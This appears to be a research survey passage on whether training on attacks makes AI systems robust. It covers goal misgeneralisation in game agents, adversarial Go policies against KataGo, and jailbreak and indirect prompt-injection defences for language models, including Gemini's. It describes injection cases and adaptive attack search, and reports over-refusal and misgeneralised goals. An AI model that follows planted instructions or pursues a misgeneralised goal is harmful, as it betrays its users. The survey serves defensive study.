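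Training on many levels did not prevent agents from overfitting to one way of winning. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right collected the coin in 59.1% of test levels where it had been moved. The coin often lay on the agent's way to the right, and a simple program that kept moving right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.5%. The trained agent's small advantage may only mean that it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed somewhat fewer coins than one that could not see them would, so the coin may have slightly influenced its behavior.

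When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often in the test, and more random placement helped further. Those levels gave the agent only a weak incentive to seek the coin. If an agent that ignores the coin still gets it in 55% of them, it loses only 0.02 × 0.45, or about 1%, of the total reward. Since even this weak incentive had a large effect, the agent must have failed earlier because training gave it no reason to look for the coin, not because the coin was hard to find.

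The 2% of levels were of the same kind as the test, so this result fits the view that exposure helps with the kinds of input it covers. But *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of the level also collected coins everywhere else. Once the coin's position varied enough that "go right" would miss some coins, training seems to have favoured the general rule of going to the coin wherever it was.

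In mazes, agents needed much more varied training before they stopped relying on location. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still ran to the corner. They then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, and these agents still relied on location until the region was quite large. One likely reason is that "go to the upper right, then look for the cheese" works very well as long as the cheese is always near that corner.

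An agent can also learn a wrong goal that nearly matched the right one in training. In another maze game, the agent collects keys to open chests and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Langosco and colleagues trained it with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. In a test with twice as many keys as chests, the agent routinely gathered all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward.

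In a last variation, the agent was trained to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in the training levels indicated whether colour or shape mattered, and more mazes with yellow lines would not have changed that. The developers would have had to include a red line or a yellow gem in training, which would have required noticing the ambiguity before the agent learned to favour one feature.

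## Do repeated rounds of attack and repair close the gaps?

After training a system on its failures, developers can attack it again, train on the new failures, and repeat. Enough rounds should remove all the system's weaknesses if their number is limited, but attackers may keep finding more if each repair fixes only a narrow set of failures. Two of the most detailed sets of experiments on this question cover reading tasks, where people write the attacks, and the board game Go, where another program learns them.

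### Three rounds of examples that fool a model

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, ran three rounds on the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Each round had four steps:

1. A paid worker reads a short passage and writes a sentence that has a given relation to it, such as contradiction.
2. The model answers immediately. If it is right, the worker tries again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones.
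3. If the model is wrong, other people check that the worker's sentence really has the intended relation.
4. The researchers train a new model on all the data so far and begin the next round with new passages.

The models became harder to fool. In the first round, 18.3% of the workers' sentences caused a confirmed error, compared with 8.1% in the second and 8.6% in the third, which used more varied passages. Part of this improvement came from replacing BERT, a language model from 2018, with the stronger RoBERTa after the first round.

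The table shows how much each round's data helped BERT on the tests from all three rounds. Guessing would score about 33%. Before any adversarial training, BERT scores zero on the first test because that test consists of examples it got wrong.

| Training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Ordinary data and round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
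| Ordinary data and rounds 1–2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Ordinary data and rounds 1–3 | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

Training on each round's data considerably improved accuracy on that round's test, but accuracy on later tests stayed near chance until training included data from those rounds. This supports the narrow-fix view less strongly than it appears to, because the tests exaggerate how narrow the fixes are. The round 2 test contains only examples that fooled models trained on round 1, so it leaves out the new examples that round 1 training had prepared them to handle.

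Tests by other researchers avoid this problem. RoBERTa's accuracy on one that requires reasoning about numbers rose from 62.1% to 80.6% when Nie and colleagues added the adversarial data to its training set. Its accuracy hardly changed on tests with misleading negations or overlapping words. About a third of the examples in the first two rounds involved numbers, so the gain came in an area the workers had covered heavily. Accuracy on ordinary test data changed by no more than about a percentage point.

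### A randomised comparison

Adversarial and ordinary datasets usually differ in who wrote them and about what. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) removed these differences by randomly assigning workers to groups that all wrote questions about the same Wikipedia passages. The answer to each question had to be in the passage. Workers in some groups saw a model's answers as they wrote and earned a 15-cent bonus for every question it got wrong. Others wrote without a model.

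The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group. The table shows how often RoBERTa gave exactly the right answer after training on about 11,300 questions. The middle column uses a random sample of all the questions workers wrote while trying to fool BERT, including those BERT answered correctly.

| Test | Questions that fooled BERT | All attempts to fool BERT | Ordinary questions |
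|---|---|---|---|
| Questions written earlier to fool RoBERTa | 21.9% | 21.3% | 12.8% |
| DROP (reasoning with numbers) | 34.1% | 38.1% | 24.4% |
| News articles | 33.8% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| Web search results | 15.3% | 17.0% | 24.9% |
| School textbooks | 25.4% | 29.8% | 35.6% |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0% | 65.4% | 66.4% |

Training on adversarial questions helped models answer other adversarial questions, including those in DROP, whose creators also tried to fool a model. On most other tests, models trained on adversarial questions did worse than models trained on ordinary ones. When the researchers trained BERT instead of RoBERTa, the models trained on ordinary questions did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets.

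The bonus probably explains much of this. Workers could see which kinds of questions the model answered well and stopped asking them. Among 1,130 held-out questions from the ordinary group, 148 began with "when" and 220 with "who". Among the questions that fooled BERT, the numbers were 50 and 159. A model trained on the questions that fooled BERT sees fewer questions about dates and people, which matter in most reading tasks. The middle column is usually better than the first, plausibly because failed attempts kept more of the variety of ordinary questions.

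Developers normally add adversarial data to their existing data instead of training on it alone, and this reduces the harm. With 23,100 existing questions added to each training set, RoBERTa scored 40.0% on the textbook questions after training on all attempts to fool BERT and 40.9% after training on ordinary questions. The added questions narrowed the gap from almost six points to 0.9, but adversarial data still showed no clear advantage outside adversarial tests.

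### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Kaushik and colleagues ran a single round with fixed models. Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran twenty rounds in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), and kept this affordable by using only ten passages. Workers wrote statements for a task in which a model decides whether a passage implies a statement. One group wrote against a model that the researchers retrained after every round, a second wrote against a model that never changed, and a third wrote without a model. Each group produced 550 statements per round.

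The main test consisted of about 1,000 statements on the same ten passages, which researchers wrote without trying to fool any particular model. Ordinary data gave the best results over the first four rounds. After that, more ordinary data helped little, while adversarial data continued to raise accuracy. After twenty rounds, the model trained on statements aimed at the regularly updated model reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the model trained on ordinary statements scored about 79%.

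A hypothetical example can help explain why the order reversed. Suppose one ordinary statement in 200 uses a rare kind of inference. Twenty rounds of ordinary writing, with about 7,700 usable statements, would include fewer than 40 examples. If the updated model learns the common kinds by round ten, workers have a reason to try the rare one. If they use it in a tenth of the next 3,500 statements, they produce 350 examples. In the early rounds, though, the common kinds matter most for accuracy, and ordinary workers supply plenty of them.

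The data fit this explanation. Statements written against the updated model used more distinct word pairs, resembled one another less, and became grammatically more complex over the rounds. They also contained fewer shortcuts. A model given the statements without the passages labeled 75.4% of the ordinary statements correctly, but 69.7% of those written against the updated model.

Retraining the model after each round explains only part of the advantage, since statements aimed at the unchanging model also beat ordinary ones by the end. In the study by Kaushik and colleagues, which also used unchanging models, adversarial data did worse than ordinary data. But that study had about three questions per passage, compared with some 700 statements per passage in the study by Wallace and colleagues. With so many examples, even workers looking for unusual cases cover the common ones.

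The tests also differed. Kaushik and colleagues tested models on unfamiliar kinds of text, while Wallace and colleagues mainly used new statements about familiar passages. When Wallace and colleagues tested their models on outside datasets, all three kinds of data gave about the same accuracy as no further training. Both studies therefore found that adversarial data did not generally improve performance on outside material. We would expect this from the coverage bound, since twenty rounds on ten passages can cover a small region very well without reaching beyond it.

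It is hard to tell from ten passages whether the method would work on a useful scale. Covering 10,000 passages as densely would take 7 million statements, and adversarial ones cost about twice as much each. A model might need far fewer per passage if what it learned on one helped with the next, but the outside tests showed no sign of this. The researchers also collected each kind of data only once, so differences between the groups of workers could have affected the result. Even on these passages, the best model remained well below the 93.2% that people achieved.

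### Using a small dose to diagnose a failure

Before paying for many rounds, developers can check whether a failure is easy to repair. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed training a model briefly on a few examples from a test it fails, then measuring its accuracy on both that test and the original one. Despite the medical name, the dose is mainly meant as a diagnosis. There are three typical results:

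- If the model does well on both tests, its original training data probably lacked variety.
- If neither score changes, the model itself is probably unable to learn what the hard test requires, at least from a small dose.
- If the original score falls, the two datasets conflict in some way, for instance because one of them contains a shortcut.

Liu and colleagues found all three outcomes. One test added the words "and false is not true" to a sentence, which misled models that treated negation as a sign of contradiction. Training on a hundred such examples closed over 90% of the gap between this test and the original one, with little loss on the original. Training on spelling mistakes helped much less, even for a version of the model that read individual letters.

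The third result is the most relevant to attack and repair, because the repair would look like a success if judged only by the hard test. On a test of reasoning with numbers, training on a hundred examples closed the whole gap for one model, but its accuracy on ordinary sentences fell substantially. Three simple rules could score over 80% on this test. For example, a sentence containing "more than" or "less than" was nearly always neutral. Nie and colleagues' model improved to 80.6% on the same test, so that improvement is weak evidence of better arithmetic, even though their model had learned from other examples.

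The same thing happened in a reading test where an attacker added a misleading sentence to the end of each passage. Training on 400 examples closed about 60% of the gap, probably because the model learned to ignore the last sentence. An attacker could defeat this by putting the misleading sentence first.

Later work found similar drawbacks. *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), which tested reasoning about tables, found that training on 100 to 300 altered examples improved results on the altered tests but worsened them on the original ones. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) suggests changes to the method for question answering, where training on the hard examples may make a model overfit to their quirks. The diagnosis is also unreliable when most of the hard examples have the same answer, because the model can learn to give that answer every time.

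### How a weak player beat KataGo

The board game Go allows a cleaner test of repeated repair than language does, because every legal move is known, the winner is clear, and a program can play thousands of games against a defence. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and remove any group of the opponent's stones that they completely surround. The strongest programs learn by playing against copies of themselves, which is called self-play. They also search through possible continuations before each move. The amount of search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions the program considers per move.

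*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The researchers trained an attacking program against a fixed copy of KataGo, and the attacker learned only from its own moves. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position to get its response, but had no access to the network's parameters.

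Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules in use. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that prevented early passing, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the attack on the repaired version of KataGo produced a very different strategy. The new attacker leads KataGo into building a ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. This attack won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than any human. Training the attacker took 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

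The attacker loses to amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the ring attack from the attacker's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. More search helped KataGo only somewhat. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games.

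### Three attempts at a defence

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had introduced, starts some self-play games from positions where a ring attack is under way. The second alternates between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. The third uses a different type of neural network. The table combines these results with those of Wang and colleagues. It also includes a lower win rate at high search from *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's own account of the 2024 tests.

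| Defence | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| None, 2022 | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| Seeded positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Seeded positions, May 2023 | Retrained ring attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Further retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
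| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Further retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Seeded positions, December 2023 | Gift attack | 512 | 91% |
| Seeded positions, May 2024 | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Last attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
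| New type of network | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

### Seeded positions

KataGo's developer began seeding self-play with ring positions in December 2022, at first in only 0.08% of games. This stopped the original attacker, which by May 2023 won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the repaired networks, it started winning again with a slightly different ring.

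The developer added more positions, and later networks had over twice as much of this training, but Tseng and colleagues still found new ring attacks. After the developer also included positions from their latest attackers, another ring attack, with a longer and larger ring, won 56% of games at 65,536 visits. Retraining one attacker against the defended program took only 8% of the compute used for the defence.

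They also found an attack that does not need a ring. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbids this. The attacker used 6% as much compute as KataGo and won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 or so at which KataGo becomes superhuman. It won far less often against deeper search.

### Nine rounds of attack and repair

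Seeding depends on people noticing and collecting the dangerous positions. Tseng and colleagues automated this by training KataGo against an attacker, training the attacker against the new KataGo, and repeating this nine times. In each repair, 18% of games were against the latest attacker and the rest were ordinary self-play, so that KataGo would still play well.

Each repair worked against the attacker it targeted. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against that attacker at 256 visits, and it continued to beat earlier attackers. But the next attacker usually learned a way to beat it. The last attacker trained with 26% as much compute as the final version of KataGo and beat it in 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

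An attacker that has had access to every earlier defence may have an unfair advantage, so Tseng and colleagues also trained one from an early version of the original attacker, without access to the intermediate defences. It also used a ring, and won 81% of games at 512 visits with less than 5% of the defender's compute.

At high search, however, this second attacker largely failed, with a win rate that stayed at about 4% at 4,096 visits even after 1,401 days of computing on one graphics chip. The original attacker had carried over quickly to high search against the undefended KataGo. The rounds of repair therefore made KataGo harder to beat at high search, although the last of the nine attackers shows that the weakness remained.

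The compute required also explains why the researchers stopped at nine rounds. In this procedure, finding new attacks took far more compute than defending against known ones, and training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders. Tseng and colleagues suggest that faster ways of finding attacks might allow training on enough of them to defend KataGo fully.

### Why the ring attacks survived

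All nine attackers exploited rings. The attacks differed in the ring's size and position, the surrounding stones and the attacker's own stones inside it. A human novice who understands one ring attack can defend against the others, but KataGo apparently learned something closer to a list of dangerous shapes. If there were 20 ring sizes, 50 positions and 30 arrangements of stones inside, there would be 30,000 variants, and nine rounds might cover only a small part of them.

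One hypothesis was that convolutional networks cause the problem. These build up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, so they might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails for a large ring. Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. At 65,536 visits, the program lost 78% of games to a retrained ring attack. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of games even to the original attacker, which had never trained against it.

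The vision transformer was somewhat weaker than KataGo, and the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it "just shy of superhuman" at 32,768 visits. Still, the result convinced at least one commenter on the forum version of *Beyond the Board*, who had suspected that convolutions were to blame and wrote that this "looks like" a mistake. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined the two designs. Tseng and colleagues describe the hybrid as more robust on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable. Architecture may therefore affect how severe the weakness is without being its main cause.

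Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a more likely cause. A program that plays copies of itself faces an opponent with the same strengths and weaknesses. If neither copy has learned to capture a ring, forming one is never punished, so training doesn't push either copy to learn about rings.

### When rounds go in circles

There is also a theoretical reason why repeated repair can fail. In some games, strategies form a cycle with no best member, as in rock-paper-scissors. Suppose that a player chooses rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, and that a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1. The most that an opponent can win on average by exploiting this player is

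$$E=\max(r-s,\; p-r,\; s-p)$$

where the three terms are what the opponent gets by always playing paper, scissors or rock.

A player who always chooses rock has E = 1, because paper beats it every time. If training switches the player to scissors, E is still 1, because an attacker can now use rock. The next repair switches to paper, and the one after that returns to rock. Each repair beats the latest attacker every time, but after three repairs the player is as exploitable as at the start. If training instead optimizes the player's worst result against all three attackers, the player has to choose each move with equal probability, and E falls to zero.

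*Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes games with cycles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, from games where a stronger player generally beats all weaker ones. Self-play produces steadily stronger players in games without cycles, but in games with them it is unclear whom an agent should be getting stronger against. At high levels of skill, Go had seemed to be mostly free of cycles. But KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the ring attacker, and the ring attacker beats KataGo, so even superhuman Go contains cycles.

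The nine rounds did not undo earlier progress, though. The final KataGo could beat all the earlier attackers, and later attackers could generally beat earlier versions of KataGo. One reason is that KataGo's training data still included games from every previous round. This avoided the forgetting that Dai and colleagues saw in image classifiers, but the data could not include attacks that no earlier round had found.

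*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook, states that self-play is guaranteed to converge to a Nash equilibrium in games like Go, where both players see the whole board and one player's gain is the other's loss. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy, so no attacker could exploit KataGo if it reached one. But the guarantee assumes that each learner eventually finds the best response to its opponent. A real network may instead settle on a strategy that looks best compared with similar ones, and never try the very different strategy that beats it.

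### Training against a population

A developer can try to avoid this by training the agent against many opponents at once. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) describes a case where training against one opponent was not enough. In earlier work with simulated wrestlers and similar robots, researchers found attackers that won by falling over or curling up in a way that disrupted the other robot's behavior. Training a robot against one such attacker protected it from that attacker, but the researchers could train another that worked just as before. The repaired robot also did worse against normal opponents.

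In Czempin and Gleave's method, a main agent plays a group of opponents that differ only in the random numbers they start from. The opponents train to beat the main agent, then the main agent trains against all of them, and the two steps repeat. Czempin and Gleave tested the method in two simple games. In Laser Tag, two players on a grid score points by hitting each other with a beam. In Simple Push, one player tries to reach one of two landmarks, while the other tries to work out which one it is and block the way.

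In Laser Tag, self-play agents trained for 25 million steps lost to attackers trained for an average of fewer than 15 million. When agents trained against 20 to 80 opponents, attackers generally needed more training to beat them, and the amount tended to rise with the number of opponents, though the results were noisy. In Simple Push, attackers no longer did better than ordinary self-play opponents against agents trained with multiple opponents, but training with more than two brought no significant further benefit.

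The method takes a lot of compute because every opponent trains for as long as the main agent. Training with 80 opponents takes 81 times as much compute as training one agent for the same number of steps. Training KataGo took the equivalent of over 15,000 days on one graphics chip, so adding even 20 opponents would raise this to over 315,000 days.

More opponents also help only if they find different strategies. Suppose that each opponent has an independent chance q of discovering a certain kind of attack. The chance that all n opponents miss it is

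$$(1-q)^n$$

If q is 5%, all 20 opponents miss the attack 36% of the time, and all 80 miss it less than 2% of the time. If opponents trained in the usual way almost never find the attack, as seems to have happened with the ring attack in ordinary self-play, adding more of them makes little difference.

Researchers have therefore tried rewarding opponents for differing from one another. Balduzzi and colleagues report that this produced stronger groups of agents than existing methods in two games about dividing resources. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (2021) rewards agents both for reaching different situations and for doing well against different opponents. This method produced the least exploitable population in simple games and better results in a football simulator. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis, describes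 a method that varies the opponent and the environment together, because some weaknesses appear only with a particular combination of the two. These ideas are promising, but covering the possible attacks is much easier in a simple game, where researchers can calculate the best one, than in Go.

### More recent experiments

Since 2024, researchers have applied attack and repair to other agents and found broadly similar problems. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attackers that share an environment with the agent they want to disrupt. The agent could train against a fixed set of attackers, but its robustness fell sharply when the attackers retrained and their number changed. A developer who knows neither the attackers' strategy nor their number cannot rely on such a repair.

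Recent work also suggests that a repaired agent needs testing against many different attackers. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tests six defended agents against 432 attackers each, which differ only in their training settings. The settings that produced the strongest 5% of attackers (about 22) were mostly different for each defence. A developer who reuses the settings that broke the last defence may therefore think a new one is safe when a slightly different attacker would break it. The same concern applies to language models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains an attacking and a defending model together, and also tests the defender with several outside attack methods.

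In other recent experiments, AI systems write the attacks and repairs as computer code. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) had coding agents attack and defend the software of a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot for eight generations. Some defences worked, but other attacks continued to get through. In generations five and six, the attackers began targeting the new defence itself. A repair in code adds a component that can have its own faults, a risk that retraining a network does not have in the same form. The experiment had only one run for each robot, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

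## Does training language models on attacks protect them from new ones?

Someone attacking a language model can write anything, whereas an attacker in Go has to make legal moves. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get an answer that the model should refuse. Someone other than the user can also attack the model by hiding instructions in an email, document or web page that it will read while working for the user.

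### How the training works

In outline, developers train a model on attacks like this:

1. They collect hostile requests from users and testers, or have another language model write them.
2. They pair each request with the response they want. For a jailbreak this is usually a refusal. For a hidden instruction, it is the task the user asked for, carried out as if the instruction were not there.
3. They add harmless requests with helpful answers, so that a model that refuses everything has a high loss.
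4. They adjust the model's parameters to make the wanted responses more likely.
5. They attack the new version, and may repeat the process.

The loss for one example is usually

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

where x is the request, y₁ to y with the subscript T are the words or word fragments of the wanted response, and p is the probability the model gives each one. If the model gives every fragment a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3. At 0.9, it is about 0.1.

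Developers can also leave the model unchanged and train a filter, a separate classifier that labels requests as hostile or harmless. *DoubtProbe* (2026) describes filters trained on curated attacks as "distribution-fitted safeguards". The term suggests that they may work only on the attacks they were trained on.

### Attacks absent from training

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this worry by leaving whole families of attack out of training for five openly available language models of 7 to 27 billion parameters. The defence is a small addition to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. It acts on a fifth of the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each word draws on the words before it. While the model reads a prompt, the defence multiplies the output of each chosen head by a factor between one fifth and five that depends on the prompt.

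The training set had only 30 examples. Half were harmful requests paired with refusals of the kind the model already gave, and half were harmless requests paired with the model's own answers. The test set had 2,115 new harmful prompts from nine families. One family contained undisguised harmful requests, another contained jailbreaks written by people, and the other seven contained prompts that programs had generated or altered. The table shows averages over the five models. "Lookalikes" are harmless requests with an alarming word or phrase, such as a question about how to shoot a goal in football.

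| Harmful requests in training | Attacks rejected | Lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 71.2% | 8.6% |
| Plain requests only | 96.44% | 10.32% |
| Human-written jailbreaks only | 98.32% | 11.12% |
| One program-generated family only | 97.18% | 11.44% |
| All three | 96.58% | 10.08% |

The defence trained only on plain requests rejected about 96% of the disguised prompts from the other eight families, compared with 69% without a defence. This is good evidence that a model can learn to reject disguises that were not in its training. Adding two more families to the training changed the rate by only 0.14 percentage points, or about 3 prompts in 2,115. Repeating the three-family training with other random seeds changed the average by as much.

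Part of the reason is probably that these models had already learned to refuse. Without any defence, they refused about 90% of the plain harmful requests. Training on attacks only had to extend those refusals to disguised versions of the same requests, so the models' earlier training may have provided the variety that is necessary according to the third view.

Disguised requests may also have similar effects inside a model. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) studied a model that takes pictures and text. It estimated how the model's internal activity differs between successful jailbreaks and refused requests, and based a defence on that difference. When the estimate came from a single category of harm, such as privacy violations, the defence worked almost as well on four other categories as it did with the general estimate. Average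 attack success differed by at most 1.8 percentage points.

The comparison by Obidov and colleagues doesn't show that variety is useless, because they kept the number of harmful examples at 15, so training on three families meant only five examples of each. On two of the five models, the three-family version rejected fewer human-written jailbreaks than the version trained on none (73% against 93% on one, and 74% against 85% on the other). With so few examples, the choice of individual prompts may matter more than the number of families. The test attacks also have limited variety, since six of the nine families use the model's internal workings to search for text that defeats it. The test leaves out requests in cipher or in other languages, which Obidov and colleagues mention as known attacks.

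Other work suggests that the choice of training attacks matters. *Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) trained a defence on two or three of five jailbreak methods and tested it on methods outside the training set. The defence improved against these unfamiliar methods, but the size of the improvement depended on which methods were used in training. The paper suggests that the defence carries over best between attacks that are related in meaning, even if they look different.

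Filters can also handle unfamiliar families of attacks when the attacks share a narrow goal. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector for attacks that try to make a model reveal its system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede a conversation. Researchers trained the detector on three of four attack families, tested it on the fourth, and repeated this for each family. It caught 99.98% of attacks on average and flagged none of the roughly 1,000 harmless prompts in each test. That result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 false alarms a day for a service that receives a million harmless prompts daily. The attacks were also not tuned to evade the detector, as a determined attacker's would be.

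### What changes when attackers adapt

An attacker who can study the defence is a harder test than one who only uses a new family of attack. Obidov and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks from two of their nine families against the version trained on plain requests. Attackers succeeded about 5% of the time without tuning their prompts to the defence and 15% of the time with tuning. The same two families succeeded 41% of the time against the undefended models, so the defence still prevented nearly two thirds of the failures.

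The difference was much larger in Google DeepMind's tests of hidden instructions. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore them. In a typical case, a user asks for a summary of an email, and the email contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The model has to learn whose instructions to follow, even though the user's words and the email reach it as one stream of text. Learning to refuse harmful requests does not solve this problem, because sending a passport number is harmless when the user wants it sent.

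The training examples covered many tools, conversations and kinds of private information. The team used automated attacks to find hidden instructions that worked, then had a model expand these into many thousands of variants. To get the right responses, they added a warning to the prompt and kept the answers in which the model completed the user's task and ignored the hidden instruction. Because these answers were close to what the model would normally write, training on them was less likely to damage its other abilities.

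The table compares Gemini 2.0, which had no defences, to Gemini 2.5, which was trained on attacks. The fixed test used attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. In the adaptive tests, three attack programs searched for new instructions to use against each model. Two of them, TAP and Actor-Critic, write ordinary language, while Beam Search produces random-looking text.

| Test | Success against Gemini 2.0 | Success against Gemini 2.5 |
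|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks, five tools absent from training | 92% | 18% |
| TAP, email tool used in training | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Actor-Critic, email tool used in training | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Beam Search, email tool used in training | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| TAP, calendar tool absent from training | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic, calendar tool absent from training | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search, calendar tool absent from training | 98.6% | 0% |

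The training seems to have removed about four fifths of the problem when measured by the fixed test alone. Shi and colleagues write that they would have overestimated the model's robustness without further tests. An attacker who can query the new model will keep searching until something works, and TAP needed only 2,160 queries to find the instruction that succeeded 94.6% of the time.

Part of the gap comes from different measures of success. The adaptive figures are for the best instruction each program found, while the fixed figure is an average over a large set. If nine of ten instructions never work and the tenth works 95% of the time, their average success rate is 9.5%. Security depends on the best one, because an attacker can send it to everyone.

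The results are less clear on whether the training carried over to new tools. TAP's success fell by 46 points with the email tool but only 5 with the calendar, which was absent from training. That fits the narrow-fix view, but the other two attacks' success fell more with the calendar than with email. An attack's appearance seems to have mattered at least as much as the tool, since Beam Search, which uses random-looking text, almost stopped working with both.

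Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many ways besides this training, so the table does not isolate the effect of exposure. Shi and colleagues think that the newer model's greater ability may have made it more susceptible to attacks in ordinary language, which would hide some of the benefit. On the other hand, the tests used the same attack programs that had supplied the training data. Shi and colleagues say that protection against unknown kinds of attack is impossible to quantify.

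Fixed attacks are still needed alongside adaptive ones to test a defence. When the team tested eight other defences on Gemini 2.0, the adaptive version of an attack did at least as well as the fixed version in 16 of 24 comparisons. In the other eight, the fixed version, which used instructions found on the undefended model, did better. The defence may have made the attacker's search harder in those cases without making the model safer.

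Later research has examined both points. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacker against each defended model, to check whether the defence works on attack patterns it wasn't trained on. *TRACER* (2026), another defence against hidden instructions, was trained and tested on the same families of attack, but with different wording. It still worked on the new wordings, so it had not simply memorised the old ones. The paper claims robustness only to "known or family-matched attacks", and reports that stronger adaptive attacks still exposed weaknesses.

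In the hardest test, adding a warning to the prompt protected Gemini better than training did. When the team placed a warning not to reveal private information after the email or calendar entry, TAP succeeded with the calendar tool 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0. With both the warning and the training, it succeeded 6.2% of the time. The warning has a drawback, though, because a user may want the model to send private information to someone they trust. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning is overfitted to their simple test, in which an attack needs only one extra action by the model.

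### Over-refusal

A model over-refuses when it rejects harmless requests, much as an autoimmune disease attacks healthy tissue. Obidov and colleagues tested for this with 250 harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, and measured how often the models answered 500 ordinary requests helpfully. A second language model judged the responses, and agreed with a human reviewer on 97% of 540 sampled responses.

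The comparison covered several defences, each trained on sets of 30 and 120 examples. Two retrain the model, one by changing all its parameters and the other by training a small set of added parameters. ASGuard rescales attention heads by fixed amounts, and DDPO adds a trained input to one of the model's internal layers.

| Defence | Attacks rejected, 30 examples | Ordinary requests answered, 30 examples | Lookalikes refused, 30 examples | Lookalikes refused, 120 examples |
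|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 99.1% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| AttentionSwitch | 96.6% | 97.7% | 10.1% | 13.0% |
| DDPO | 96.0% | 91.2% | 12.2% | 9.3% |
| ASGuard | 79.5% | 97.8% | 11.7% | 16.9% |
| Retraining, added parameters | 95.6% | 67.6% | 32.7% | 40.8% |
| Retraining, all parameters | 96.1% | 24.6% | 81.6% | 83.8% |

Retraining all the parameters led models to reject about as many attacks as AttentionSwitch did. But most of the retrained models also refused nearly every lookalike and answered few ordinary requests. Four of the five dropped to about 25% on a multiple-choice knowledge test, the score expected from guessing among four options. This form of retraining had broken them, so the result does not show what happens when a company retrains a model on a large and varied collection.

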